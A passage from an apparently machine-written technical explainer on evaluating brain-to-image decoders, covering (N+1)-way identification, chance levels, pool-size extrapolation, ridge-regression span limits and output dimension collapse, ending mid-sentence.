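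The same reasoning applies to a decoder with a hit rate of 10% on the pool of 8,860. Each hit has a likelihood ratio of 886 compared with uniform guessing, but only about 22 compared with guessing within one of 40 equal clusters, where there are effectively 222 options. The ratio has no upper limit compared with a decoder that returns a single stored vector, since such a decoder never scores a hit. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the alternative explanation, and Kamitani and Shirakawa advise researchers to state which one they tested.

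They also recommend drawing the wrong candidates from the same category as the true one, controlling simple visual cues such as brightness, and testing on categories that were absent from training. An (N+1)-way pool cannot meet all of these conditions by itself, because a category absent from training has no training items to use as wrong candidates. The tester must therefore add other untrained items from that category.

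### Limits of the likelihood-ratio argument

A shuffled baseline can have the same faults as the analysis that produced it. If the tester tries many analyses and reports the best, the baseline needs to run the same analyses on the shuffled data and take the best result too. If each of 30 independent analyses has a probability of 0.0057 of producing two or more hits by guessing, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0057)^30, or about 16%.

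Identification can also be circular. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025), a reanalysis by Kamitani, Shirakawa and others, examined pictures that a method had generated by matching CLIP features decoded from brain activity. The pictures differed substantially from the targets, but pairwise identification was still about 75% correct with CLIP features, compared with close to the chance level of 50% with pixel correlation. The CLIP score mainly reflected the generator's success in matching the features it was given. Applying (N+1)-way identification to the decoder's output, before a picture is generated, avoids this particular problem.

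Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that a harder test lowers the hit rate of genuine decoders as well as spurious ones. They therefore recommend maximising the likelihood ratio of a hit, which is the genuine hit rate divided by the spurious one. Minimising the spurious rate does not always achieve this. If a harder test cuts the genuine hit rate from 90% to 10% but the spurious rate only from 1% to 0.45%, the ratio falls from 90 to about 22.

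A miss loses even more of its value as evidence in the harder test. In the easier test, a genuine decoder misses 10% of the time and a spurious one 99% of the time, so one miss is strong evidence against the decoder. In the harder test, the rates are 90% and 99.55%, so one miss is almost no evidence. The two decoders are easy to distinguish again over 982 photographs, where the genuine one would be expected to score about 98 hits and the spurious one about four. But this comparison requires an estimate of how often a genuine decoder would succeed on equally noisy recordings, which can't be derived from either chance level.

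## Why does the same model score higher on other identification tests?

Most published identification scores come from two easier tests, which normally leave out the training items and use only test items as candidates. In pairwise identification, the tester compares the prediction with the true item and one other test item, and counts a hit if the true item is more similar to the prediction. The score is the percentage of hits across all n(n − 1) comparisons, where n is the number of test items, and chance is 50%. In test-only identification, the tester compares the prediction with all n test items at once and counts a hit if the true item is the most similar, so chance is 1/n.

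Adding a second test item, U = (0, 0.707, 0.707), to the earlier worked example shows the difference. U lies halfway between B and C, and the person is still looking at T. Decoder 1's prediction has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with T and 0.54 with U, while Decoder 2's has 0.78 with T and 0.07 with U. Both decoders therefore succeed in the pairwise comparison, and also in test-only identification, because T and U are the only test items. Decoder 2 has the wider margin because its prediction is so unlike U. It failed against the training set because A matched its prediction better than T did, but neither of these tests includes A, so neither reveals the error.

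A decoder can also get a high pairwise score when many rivals beat the true item. If it wins 95% of its comparisons among the 982 test photographs of the Natural Scenes Dataset, an average of 49 photographs match its prediction better than the true one does. At the same rate in a pool of 8,860, the average would be 443. Pairwise identification gives the decoder credit for each rival that the true item beats, whereas the other two tests give credit only if the true item beats every rival.

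### What can a decoder score from the category alone?

Shirakawa and colleagues give a formula for the pairwise score of a decoder that recognises categories and nothing finer. Suppose the test set contains k categories of equal size. A randomly chosen rival belongs to the same category as the true item with probability 1/k, and the decoder can then only guess, so it is right half the time. With probability 1 − 1/k the rival belongs to another category, and the decoder is right with some probability q between 0.5 and 1. Adding the two cases gives

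Acc = 0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)q.

If the decoder never confuses two categories, q = 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − 1/(2k). The score is then 75% for two categories, 90% for five and 95% for ten, even though the decoder has no information about the individual picture. A decoder that sometimes confuses categories can still score high, for example 86% with ten categories and q = 0.9.

The formula assumes a large test set. In a small one, the true item makes up a larger share of its own category, so a rival is less likely to come from that category and the score is slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues calculate the exact probability that a rival shares the true item's category, which for n test items is (n/k − 1)/(n − 1) instead of 1/k. They apply it to NSD-Imagery, a set of recordings of people imagining pictures they had memorised. Its 18 targets come in three sets of six, so a decoder that could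 tell only the sets apart would score 85.3%, while the simpler formula gives 83.3%. For the 12 targets that are pictures, in two sets of six, the exact score is 77.3% and the simpler formula gives 75%.

The same calculation applies to the 982 test photographs of the Natural Scenes Dataset, again assuming 40 equal clusters. A decoder that always finds the right cluster and guesses within it would get 98.8% of pairwise comparisons right. The same decoder would pick the right photograph about 4% of the time in the test-only pool, and only 0.45% of the time, its category-only chance, in the pool of 8,860.

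Choosing rivals from the true item's own category removes this advantage, and such a decoder then falls to 50%. Drawing rivals from the whole test set, as is usual, keeps the advantage. Kamitani and Shirakawa note that one coarse property, such as brightness, may be enough to rule out a rival from another category. Shirakawa and colleagues also observed that when a category was missing from training, a decoder often failed to identify that category but still had above-chance pairwise scores.

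### How much does pool size matter by itself?

Even without categories, a true item is less likely to rank first when it has more rivals. A simple model of this effect alone assumes that all candidates' similarity scores are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, and that the true item's mean is d standard deviations above each rival's.

Set the rivals' mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The true item then has score x with probability density φ(x − d), where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. A single rival scores less than x with probability Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution, and N independent rivals all do so with probability Φ(x)^N. Averaging over x gives the identification rate:

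P(N) = ∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)^N dx, taken over all values of x.

For a single rival, this simplifies to Φ(d/√2), so a pairwise score determines d. The integral then gives the rate for any other pool. The table shows the results for the 982 test photographs and the pool of 8,860.

| Pairwise accuracy | d | Rate among 982 candidates | Rate among 8,860 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.95 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
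| 90% | 1.81 | 8.9% | 2.7% |
| 95% | 2.33 | 20% | 7.6% |
| 99% | 3.29 | 52% | 31% |

The rates fall so far because the true item has to score higher than the best rival, not just a typical one. Among 8,859 rivals, the highest score is usually about 3.8 standard deviations above the rivals' mean. A decoder with a pairwise accuracy of 95% places the true item an average of only 2.33 standard deviations above that mean, so the true item comes first only when its score is unusually high.

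The table also shows that the choice of test can shrink or widen the differences between decoders. Pairwise scores of 95% and 99% are only four percentage points apart, but the corresponding rates in the large pool differ by a factor of four. None of the rates is near the nominal chance of 0.011%. Under this model, even a pairwise score of 75% corresponds to about 25 times that.

### Can a tester predict the score in a larger pool?

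The Gaussian model is convenient, but real similarity scores need not follow it. A more general result comes from Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*. For each test recording, let C be the probability that the true item beats one rival drawn at random. Let D(u) be the share of recordings for which C is at most u. Zheng and colleagues prove that the expected accuracy with K candidates is

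1 − (K − 1) ∫ D(u) u^(K−2) du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1.

*Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (Slavutsky and Benjamini, 2020) shows that this expression equals the average of C^(K−1) over recordings. For each recording, if the true item beats each rival independently with probability C, it beats all K − 1 rivals with probability C^(K−1). Averaging over recordings gives the accuracy. Kay and colleagues had used the same idea to extrapolate to billions of images, with h = 1 − C as the probability of losing to one rival.

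A pairwise score is the average of C, so very different sets of values can give the same score. If C is 0.95 for every recording, the pairwise score is 95% and the rate in a pool of 8,860 is 0.95^8,859, which is effectively zero. If C is 1 for nine recordings in ten and 0.5 for the tenth, the pairwise score is still 95%, but the rate in the large pool is 90%. The table above gives 7.6% only because the Gaussian model assumes a particular spread of values between these extremes.

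A decoder that knows only the item's category is a realistic case in which C has a different spread. With 40 equal clusters, the true item ranks above every photograph outside its cluster and at random within it, so C is spread evenly between 0.975 and 1, with an average of 98.75%. From that average, the Gaussian model would predict an identification rate of about 27% among 8,860 candidates. The correct rate, found by averaging C^8,859, is 0.45%.

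The theorem still holds when the candidates fall into categories, as long as all candidates are independent random draws from one population and each candidate's score does not depend on which other candidates are in the pool or on their training data.

Many collections of pictures violate the first condition because their designers chose the categories first and the pictures second. Suppose a test set has one photograph from each of 100 categories, as some EEG test sets do on a larger scale, so that no true item has a rival from its own category. Adding a second photograph from each category gives every true item a close rival of a kind that the small pool lacked, so a prediction based on the small pool will be too high. Zheng and colleagues say that their analysis does not yet cover sampling in clusters.

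(N+1)-way identification violates the second condition. Adding another new photograph to a test-only pool does not change a trained decoder, so the scores of the existing candidates stay the same. But the training photographs helped to set the decoder's weights, and its predictions may be systematically closer to them than to new photographs. We can therefore use the theorem to predict how well a decoder would do among 8,860 new photographs, but not how well it would do when 8,859 of the candidates are the training set.

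Even where both conditions hold, a result from a small pool gives limited information about the result in a large one. For a recording with C = 0.999, the true item comes first 37% of the time among 982 candidates, but only 0.01% of the time among 8,860. When it comes first in the smaller pool, the tester cannot tell from that result alone whether it would also come first in the larger one.

Zheng and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the missing information. Their own method fits a flexible curve for D(u) to the accuracies in smaller pools. Kay and colleagues' method smooths the distribution of rivals' scores, estimates C for each recording and raises that estimate to the required power. Raising it to a high power can introduce a large bias, because an estimate that is right on average before this step is no longer right on average afterwards.

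In simulations with 5,000 classes, the curve-fitting method predicted accuracy at 10,000 classes with a typical error of at most 0.9 percentage points, but the error grew to as much as 5.4 points at 100,000. On real data, Zheng and colleagues used classifiers that recognise characters of Telugu, an Indian script, and tried to predict accuracy with 400 characters from only 20. The curve-fitting method predicted 88% for one classifier that actually scored 71%. For another, which scored 99%, the smoothing method predicted 49%. Starting from 100 characters, the curve-fitting method was much closer, with predictions of 72% and 98% for the same two classifiers. (None of these classifiers met the condition that scores be independent of the other classes, which makes the test harsher than the theory requires.)

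Slavutsky and Benjamini later trained a neural network that uses the similarity scores and the accuracies in smaller pools. In most of their simulations, it predicted accuracy at up to 20 times the original number of classes with a median error below five percentage points. Going from 982 candidates to 8,860 is a ninefold increase, which is within the range of these experiments, while going from two to 8,860 is a more than 4,000-fold increase, far beyond it. A tester who wants to estimate performance in a larger pool should therefore start from the ranks in the full test-only pool rather than the pairwise average.

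### Scoring a picture in the feature space that produced it

Circular scoring can also raise identification scores for reconstructed pictures, independently of the pool's size or content. It occurs when the tester scores a picture in the same feature space that the generator used to build it. The score then mostly repeats a comparison between the decoded features and the target that the tester could have made before the generator produced the picture.

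*Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* found an example in Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima's method for reconstructing pictures that people imagine. The method normally matches both VGG19 and CLIP features. The reanalysis removed the VGG19 features, which carry most of the visual detail, and generated pictures from the decoded CLIP features alone. Pairwise accuracy was then about 75% in CLIP space but near chance by pixel correlation.

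Those figures come from only ten natural images, and a decoder that could only sort them into two groups of five would score about 78%. The 75% is therefore compatible with the CLIP predictions containing some real information about content, but it does not show that the pictures resemble their targets.

The pixel correlation result also needs care, because a recognisable shape that is slightly displaced can have a low pixel correlation with its target. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original iCNN study reported 51.9% pairwise accuracy by pixel correlation for imagined shapes, while human judges matched the same kind of reconstruction to its target 83.2% of the time. Near-chance accuracy by pixel correlation is good evidence that the layout is wrong, but weaker evidence that a picture has no recognisable content.

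An independent measure of perceptual similarity avoids both problems. The reanalysis compared versions of the method with and without its new components, using several measures that had played no part in generating the pictures. One was DreamSim, which estimates how similar two pictures look to people. No version was consistently better than the others. Koide-Majima and colleagues had reported a large improvement over iCNN, from 50.4% to 75.6% for imagined natural images, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the study had scored each method with its own weighted similarity measure, so the two percentages are not on the same scale. The group that did the reanalysis also developed iCNN and has an interest in the outcome, but it used the published code and decoded features of the method it criticised.

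### Comparing retrieval results from 2026

Zhang and colleagues conclude that two accuracies can be ranked only if both are reported with the number of candidates, the rule for choosing the wrong ones, and the space used to measure similarity. Their proposed reporting checklist also asks for the proportion of wrong candidates from the true item's category. They applied the checklist to ten studies, and none reported all of these details in full.

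The measure of similarity can change a model's score even when the chance level is the same. In a comparison of imagery decoders on NSD-Imagery, iCNN's reconstructions of imagined targets scored 66% with human judges and 42% with CLIP features, with chance at 50% in both tests. (The human figure includes targets imagined from single words, but this does not explain the gap, because the judges' scores for the pictures alone were slightly higher.) The rule for choosing wrong alternatives can also prevent realism from giving a reconstruction an unfair advantage. Some tests with human judges pair each reconstruction with one that the same system produced from different brain data, so both pictures look equally realistic.

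Two retrieval studies from 2026 give enough detail to present their results this way. Both measure cosine similarity in a 512-dimensional CLIP space, and neither includes training items in the pool.

| Study and decoder | Source of test items | Candidates | True item counted if in top | Chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciferri and colleagues, ridge regression | Natural Scenes Dataset | 982 test photographs | 1 | 0.10% | 15.8% |
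| Same | Same | Same | 3 | 0.31% | 29.5% |
| Ciferri and colleagues, contrastive decoder | Same | Same | 1 | 0.10% | 24.3% |
| Same | Same | Same | 3 | 0.31% | 43.6% |
| Khajehnejad and colleagues, shared decoder | Natural Scenes Dataset | About 12,500 held-out items from seven datasets | 10 | 0.08% | 21.7% |
| Same | BOLD Moments Dataset | Same | 10 | 0.08% | 38.1% |
| Same | Natural Object Dataset | Same | 10 | 0.08% | 0.3% |

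The figure of 12,500 follows from the reported chance level, since ten places out of 12,500 is 0.08%.

Ciferri and colleagues averaged their results over four participants. Their best decoder is linear, like ridge regression, but ridge regression minimises the squared error of each prediction, while contrastive training rewards a prediction for being more similar to its own photograph than to the others in the same batch. The decoder is therefore trained on a form of identification. A more complex, non-linear version scored lower, ranking the correct photograph first 20.9% of the time, so the gain over ridge regression came from the objective and not from added complexity.

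In the same study, the contrastive decoder identified spoken sentences 42.0% of the time, pieces of music 33.1% of the time and photographs 24.3% of the time. Ranking these results by percentage would be misleading because there were only 250 candidate sentences and 60 candidate pieces of music. The decoder's accuracy was about 240 times chance for photographs, 105 times for sentences and 20 times for music. Neither ranking shows which kind of content the decoder recovers best, because the candidates in one pool may also be more alike than those in another.

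When Khajehnejad and colleagues restricted the candidates to the dataset that the recording came from, accuracy generally rose, as expected with a smaller pool. Their 21.7% for the Natural Scenes Dataset is not directly comparable with Ciferri and colleagues' 24.3%, because they counted an attempt as correct if the true item ranked in the top ten, and their pool was about 13 times as large. For the Natural Object Dataset, the decoder scored nearly four times chance, but the true item ranked outside the top ten in more than 99% of attempts.

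If the Gaussian model applied and the added candidates were new photographs, enlarging the pool to 8,860 would lower the first-place rate of Ciferri and colleagues' contrastive decoder from 24.3% to about 10%, and that of their ridge regression from 15.8% to about 6%. The model fits these data only roughly. From the first-place rates, it predicts top-three rates of 39% and 27%, somewhat below the observed 43.6% and 29.5%. This is the kind of error to expect if a few similar photographs, perhaps from the same category, often keep the true one out of first place.

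A rate of 6% would mean more than 50 hits among the 982 test photographs, whereas the CLIP decoders that Shirakawa and colleagues tested scored nearly 0%. Those decoders also used ridge regression and the same split of the dataset, but they predicted much larger arrays of CLIP features, so the comparison is not exact. Still, it suggests that pool size alone is unlikely to account for the near-zero score. A tester could check this by running one decoder twice, first with 8,859 new photographs as the other candidates and then with its 8,859 training photographs. The Natural Scenes Dataset already has suitable photographs, since each participant saw thousands that the others did not. If the two pools were the same size and had similar subject matter, a lower score in the second run would have to be due to the decoder's training on those photographs.

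## Why does a model that recalls training patterns score near zero?

A decoder that returns a single stored vector never scores a hit. Ridge regression, which Brain-Diffuser uses, instead blends the feature vectors of its training items, but the blend can still match those items better than it matches a new one.

### Ridge regression as a weighted sum

Let X be a table of the training recordings, with one row per item and one column per voxel. Let F be the matching table of feature vectors, whose rows are t₁ to t_N. Ridge regression chooses the weights W that minimise

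Σᵢ |tᵢ − Wᵀxᵢ|² + λ|W|²,

where xᵢ is the recording for training item i, |W|² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀF,

where I is the identity matrix. For a new recording x, the decoder therefore predicts

ŷ = Wᵀx = FᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x = Fᵀm = Σᵢ mᵢtᵢ.

Here m = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x is a list of N numbers, one for each training item. The prediction is the sum of the training vectors weighted by these numbers, whatever the new recording contains. The weights can be negative and need not add up to 1.

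An equivalent formula for the weights is m = (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Xx, where Xx lists the inner product of the new recording with each stored recording. When the penalty λ is large, mᵢ is roughly proportional to this inner product, so the items whose recordings most resemble the new one contribute most. When λ is smaller, the weights also correct for similarities among the stored recordings.

The formula for m does not include the features. The decoder predicts every feature from the same voxels with the same penalty, so every feature gets the same N weights. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, this means that all predictions lie in the span of the training vectors, the set of their weighted sums. The span is the same for fMRI and MEG, and for seen and imagined pictures, as long as the training items are the same.

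Both decoders in the earlier worked example fit this description. Decoder 1 predicted 0.6A + 0.5B + 0.1C, which was a hit, and decoder 2 predicted 0.95A + 0.1B, which was a miss.

### Two causes of output dimension collapse

In output dimension collapse, a decoder's predictions stay within a small subspace fixed by its training outputs. Shirakawa and colleagues introduced the term and attributed the problem to clustered training items. Otsuka and colleagues showed that having too few training items can cause it even without clusters.

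N training vectors span at most N dimensions, so if each has d entries and N is less than d, a decoder that predicts weighted sums of them cannot produce every possible feature vector. Suppose the decoder predicts three features and has only two training items, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). In both, the third number equals twice the first plus the second, so the same is true of every weighted sum. The decoder therefore cannot predict (1, 1, 1) from any recording. Otsuka and colleagues call the ratio N/d the data scale. For Brain-Diffuser's CLIP vision features, it is 8,859/197,376, or about 0.045.

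Clustered training data also confine the predictions, but less strictly. Half a million photographs in 40 tight clusters may span the whole feature space, but most of their variation lies between the clusters. The 40 cluster centres differ in at most 39 directions, and regression on noisy data suppresses the rest. In the simplest case, each recording is the feature vector plus independent noise of variance s² in every direction. With plenty of data, the regression multiplies the signal in a direction with training variance v by v/(v + s²). If s² = 1, a direction between clusters with v = 10 keeps 91% of its signal, while a direction within clusters with v = 0.1 keeps only 9%. The predictions therefore end up near the cluster centres and lose most of what distinguishes one giraffe photograph from another.

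### Why an average favours its own members

Suppose that a decoder recovers the right cluster and predicts the average of its n training members. Write each member as tᵢ = c + eᵢ, where c is the cluster centre and eᵢ is the member's deviation from it. The test item is y = c + e, with a new deviation e. The prediction is c + ē, where ē is the average of the n old deviations. Its inner products with the two kinds of candidate are

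- test item: (c + ē)·c + c·e + ē·e
- training member: (c + ē)·c + c·eᵢ + ē·eᵢ

(Ranking by inner product is the same as ranking by cosine if all candidates have the same length.)

The new deviation is unrelated to the old ones, so ē·e is zero on average. But ē contains eᵢ/n, so ē·eᵢ is |eᵢ|²/n on average. Being part of the average therefore gives each training member an advantage of about |e|²/n over the test item.

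How much this gain matters depends on its size relative to the random variation in the inner products. If the deviations have variance σ² in each of d independent directions and the average has n members, the gain is dσ²/n and the standard deviation of ē·e is σ²√(d/n). The gain is therefore √(d/n) standard deviations, which increases with d and decreases with n.

If the Natural Scenes Dataset has 40 equal clusters, each has about 221 training members. With 512 independent directions, each member has an advantage of about 1.5 standard deviations over the test item, which ranks first about once in 40,000 attempts. A random guess within the cluster would succeed once in 222 attempts, or 0.45% of the time. With only 20 independent directions, the advantage is 0.3 standard deviations and the test item ranks first 0.19% of the time, a little under half the rate of random guessing.

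These figures leave out c·e and c·eᵢ, which favour neither new nor old items but add random variation that dilutes the advantage. The vector also has far fewer independent directions than entries if many features rise and fall together.

Real ridge weights are unequal. A training member with weight mᵢ gains mᵢ|eᵢ|², which can be far more than 1/221 of |eᵢ|² if its recording resembles the new one. If the decoder recovers a share s of the test item's deviation, the test item gains s|e|². Chance variation aside, the test item ranks first if s is greater than the largest weight on any training member. If the decoder's weights are spread over many training items, it may therefore need to recover only a small part of what is distinctive about a photograph.

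### When can a confined decoder still succeed?

A model that can only predict weighted sums of training patterns can still identify a new item. In the worked example, T lies halfway between A and B, so a weighted sum of A and B can match it perfectly. If B were missing from the training set, the closest available prediction to T would be (0.707, 0, 0), which points in the same direction as A, so the decoder would choose A instead of T.

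A short calculation gives the general condition. Scale the test vector y and all the training vectors to length 1, and let P project any vector onto the span of the training vectors. Py is then the point in the span closest to y, and so the best possible prediction in terms of squared error. The remainder, y − Py, is at right angles to everything in the span, which gives

Py·y = |Py|² and Py·tᵢ = y·tᵢ.

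Py therefore identifies the test item only if

|Py|² > maxᵢ y·tᵢ.

The right-hand side is the test item's cosine with its nearest training item. If |Py|² = 0.8, a nearest cosine of 0.7 gives a hit and one of 0.85 gives a miss. In the example without B, |Py|² is 0.5 and the nearest cosine is 0.707. So a near-duplicate in the training set can cause a miss even when the span contains most of the test vector.

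Adding training items has two opposing effects. It can add directions to the span, which increases |Py|², but it also adds candidates, one of which may be closer to the test item than any existing one. More photographs of giraffes may mostly add closer candidates, while photographs of new kinds of things are more likely to add directions.

The condition applies to the prediction with the smallest squared error, which is not always the best one for identification. In the case with |Py|² = 0.8 and a nearest cosine of 0.85, subtracting half of the nearest training vector from Py changes the inner products to 0.375 with the test item and 0.35 with that training item. The new prediction is further from y but now ranks y above that training item. A decoder trained for identification could learn to exaggerate such differences, whereas ridge regression is fitted only to reduce squared error.

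### Simulations with clustered data

Shirakawa and colleagues simulated the effect of clusters. They drew feature vectors from a chosen number of clusters, multiplied them by random weights and added noise to produce artificial brain activity. They then trained ridge regression to recover the features from that activity. Every run used 500,000 training samples, so a shortage of data could not explain any failure.

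The test items came from either a training cluster or a new one. The researchers compared each prediction with the centres of all the training clusters and the new cluster, and selected the most similar centre. This is like (N+1)-way identification with clusters in place of individual items.

The model identified items from the training clusters perfectly. Its accuracy on items from a new cluster was 0% when there were few training clusters, but rose to match its accuracy on the training clusters when there were many. Spreading the items more widely within each cluster had a similar effect. The failure therefore came from the lack of variety in the training data, and more samples from the same few clusters would not have fixed it.

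Shirakawa and colleagues also measured how many training clusters the decoder needed before it identified more than half of the items from a new cluster. The number grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. If a decoder needed a training cluster close to every possible test item, the number would grow exponentially. With ten positions along each dimension, there are 100 combinations in two dimensions and a million in six. Linear growth suggests that the training clusters only need to vary along every dimension, so that the decoder can predict each dimension and combine the predictions.

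The simulated brain activity was a linear function of the features, which suits a linear decoder, so real recordings may require more variety. CLIP's effective number of dimensions is also unclear, since many of its features are correlated. But if it is in the hundreds, the 40 or so clusters in the Natural Scenes Dataset are probably too few.

### Measuring the best possible prediction

Otsuka and colleagues use Py to measure how much collapse limits a decoder. In terms of the training table, it is

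Py = Fᵀ(FFᵀ)⁺Fy,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, a generalised inverse that exists for every matrix. The calculation requires only the feature vectors, so researchers can do it before they scan anyone and change their pictures if the result is poor. The only matrix to invert has N rows and N columns, which keeps the calculation practical even with millions of features.

The squared error of any prediction in the span then splits into two parts:

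|ŷ − y|² = |ŷ − Py|² + |Py − y|².

The first term on the right, |ŷ − Py|², is the error within the span, which better recordings or a better fit could reduce. The second term, |Py − y|², is the error outside the span, which remains even with noise-free recordings. If y has length 1, this equals 1 − |Py|², so this calculation also gives one side of the condition for a hit.

Otsuka and colleagues applied the method to Deeprecon with VGG19 features, replacing Shen and colleagues' sparse decoder with ridge regression. They kept eight, four, two or one of the training images from each of the 150 categories, or 1,200, 600, 300 and 150 images in total. The error outside the span grew as the number of images fell. Pictures generated from the best possible predictions became visibly worse, while those from the true features were nearly perfect.

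The test categories in Deeprecon are absent from training, which alone could have caused the error. To check, the researchers replaced the images from 50 training categories with other images from the 50 natural test categories. The error outside the span remained large and followed the same trend, so the small number of images was enough to cause the error.

With all 1,200 images, the error outside the span made up on average 70% of the decoder's total error for natural test images and 40% for artificial shapes. A perfect scanner would have removed only about 30% of the error for natural images. The share for shapes may be lower because the decoder makes larger errors within the span, so it doesn't show that shapes lie closer to the span. The results were similar for the other two participants. With Brain-Diffuser's features, the error outside the span made up an even larger share.

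These figures measure squared error, so they don't translate directly into an identification score. A prediction can be far from the true vector and still be closer to it than to any training item. A tester can check whether the span causes the low score by running (N+1)-way identification on Py itself. If these best possible predictions also score near 0%, a low score for the actual decoder is little evidence about the brain recordings. If they score near 100%, the span doesn't cause the misses.

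### Choosing separate voxels for each feature

Sparse regression can predict vectors outside the span of the training vectors because it selects a different set of voxels for each feature. Each feature then has its own weights on the training items, so the prediction is no longer a weighted sum of whole training vectors. In the example with three features, the decoder could use a voxel for the third feature that it doesn't use for the other two, and so could predict (1, 1, 1).

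Being able to leave the span does not guarantee a better prediction. Otsuka and colleagues worked out when selection helps in a model with equal numbers of voxels and features, in which each feature depends on only a few voxels. Let γ be the data scale, p the share of voxels that the decoder keeps for each feature, π the share of all the relevant voxels that it keeps, and σ the noise level relative to the signal. With many voxels and a well-chosen penalty, the average squared error per feature is approximately

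R = v{1 + [b + √(b² + 4ρ²τ²)]/(2ρ)},

where v = 1 − π + σ², τ² = π/v, ρ = p/γ and b = τ²(ρ − 1) − ρ.

The table uses this formula with a data scale of 0.2 and 2% of the voxels relevant to each feature. Selection by correlation keeps the voxels that correlate most strongly with the feature in the training data. A second formula in the same paper gives the shares of relevant voxels that this method finds.

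| Noise level σ | Voxels kept | Share of relevant voxels kept | Error R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All | 100% | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 10%, at random | 10% | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10%, by correlation | 92% | 0.17 |
| 5 | All | 100% | 25.99 |
| 5 | 10%, by correlation | 16% | 26.00 |

For comparison, a decoder that always predicted the average would have an error of 1.01 at the low noise level and 26.00 at the high one. Good selection reduces the error by about four fifths at the low noise level, but at the high level, selection misses most of the relevant voxels and brings no benefit.

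Real recordings are closer to the noisy case. Otsuka and colleagues used repeated viewings of the same pictures to estimate that the noise in single Deeprecon recordings is five to six times as large as the signal. Averaging repeated recordings would lower that ratio. When they trained both kinds of decoder on 150 to 1,200 images, sparse regression reduced the error for VGG19 features only modestly.

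The model also assumes that each feature depends on few voxels. This is plausible for the intermediate layers of VGG19, whose units respond to particular patterns in particular parts of the picture, much as cells in the visual cortex do. CLIP tends to spread information over many features, so each feature may depend on many voxels. When the same experiment used CLIP features, sparse regression had no advantage.

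### Does regression or feature choice explain the CLIP result?

The difference between the near-zero CLIP scores and the moderate VGG19 scores may come partly from the regression, since Ozcelik and VanRullen's decoder uses the same voxels for all features and the VGG19 decoder does not. Shen and colleagues selected at most 500 voxels for each VGG19 unit. Horikawa and Kamitani used the same limit in *Attention modulates neural representation to render reconstructions according to subjective appearance* (2022), so selecting voxels separately for each VGG19 unit is an established practice.

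The sizes of the feature vectors suggest that a shortage of training data alone cannot explain the contrast. The table gives the data scale for 8,859 training photographs.

| Features | Length of vector | Data scale |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP text | 59,136 | 0.15 |
| CLIP vision | 197,376 | 0.045 |
| VGG19, last group of convolutional layers | 100,352 | 0.088 |
| VGG19, fourth group | 401,408 | 0.022 |
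| VGG19, first group | 3,211,264 | 0.003 |

Most of these VGG19 layers have fewer training photographs per feature than either kind of CLIP features. Based on the number of dimensions alone, we would expect most of the VGG19 layers to collapse more severely if both methods used shared voxels. Their better scores must therefore come from the separate voxels, some property of the features, or both. That property may be clustering, since the CLIP text features of the photographs fall into about 40 groups.

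Otsuka and colleagues' experiment on Deeprecon comes closest to a direct comparison because it covers both kinds of regression with both kinds of features. Changing the regression made little difference to the error for VGG19 and almost none for CLIP. This counts against the idea that sparse regression would have fixed the CLIP decoder.

This evidence is not decisive, though, so the cause of the contrast in the 8,860-way experiment remains open. The experiment measured squared error for 50 test images and one participant, and a small reduction in error can move a prediction past its nearest training item. The researchers also changed the ridge penalty from 1,000 to 60,000 for CLIP but kept the sparse decoder's settings the same as for VGG19, which may have disadvantaged sparse regression. Deeprecon also has far fewer training images than the Natural Scenes Dataset and comes from a weaker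 scanner (3 tesla instead of 7).

### Nonlinear decoders

Making a decoder nonlinear does not necessarily free it from the span. Kernel regression, for example, replaces the inner products between recordings with a nonlinear measure of similarity. Otsuka and colleagues show that its prediction is

ŷ = Fᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k,

where K lists the similarities among the training recordings and k lists their similarities to the new one. The weights change, but the result is still a weighted sum of training vectors. Partial least squares, a linear method that first compresses the recordings, has the same property. So do some very wide neural networks, whose training is mathematically close to kernel regression.

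An ordinary network also has this limit if its last layer is linear and training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on that layer's squared weights. At the minimum, the last layer is a ridge regression from the previous layer's activity to the features, so the derivation for ridge regression applies. The earlier layers affect only the weights in the sum. If training stops early, the limit may not hold exactly, because the last layer may retain part of its random starting weights.

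Shirakawa and colleagues argue that nonlinear decoders may be even more prone to collapse, because they are flexible enough to fit the training data more closely. Otsuka and colleagues consider it unsettled whether nonlinear decoders can predict truly new items, and call for a rigorous analysis.

*MIRAGE* (Kneeland, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It describes a system that trains on brain activity from seen pictures and then reconstructs imagined ones. Replacing the system's ridge regression with the nonlinear networks of two earlier systems, MindEye1 and MindEye2, made reconstructions of both seen and imagined pictures worse. Kneeland and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

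Their tests with human judges show a similar pattern for complete systems. With simple pictures, the judges matched MindEye2's reconstructions to the right target 75.5% of the time when the person in the scanner had seen the picture, but only 50.2% when they had imagined it (chance is 50%). For MIRAGE, the figures were 80.8% and 73.9%. A nonlinear decoder can evidently do well on seen pictures and fail under new conditions. But the two systems also differ in their features and image generators, and imagined pictures produce a weaker signal than seen ones. A network that had overfitted to noise could also fail this way without favouring its training items, and none of these tests included the training items as candidates.

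## What happens when training items closely resemble the test items?

A training item can outrank the true item because the decoder has recalled it or because the two items are alike. A decoder's predictions are never exact, so when a training item is similar enough to a test item, noise can make it the better match. Such near-duplicates lower the (N+1)-way score of a decoder that has recovered a great deal about the new item. They also raise most other scores of a decoder that has only recalled a training item.

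### The chance of beating a near-duplicate

Suppose that a decoder predicts the test item's true vector y plus random noise, without any pull towards the training items. A near-duplicate t lies at distance d from y. The prediction ends up closer to t only if the noise carries it more than halfway along the line from y to t, which is a distance of d/2. Noise at right angles to that line makes no difference, because it adds the same amount to both squared distances. If the noise along the line follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the test item wins with probability

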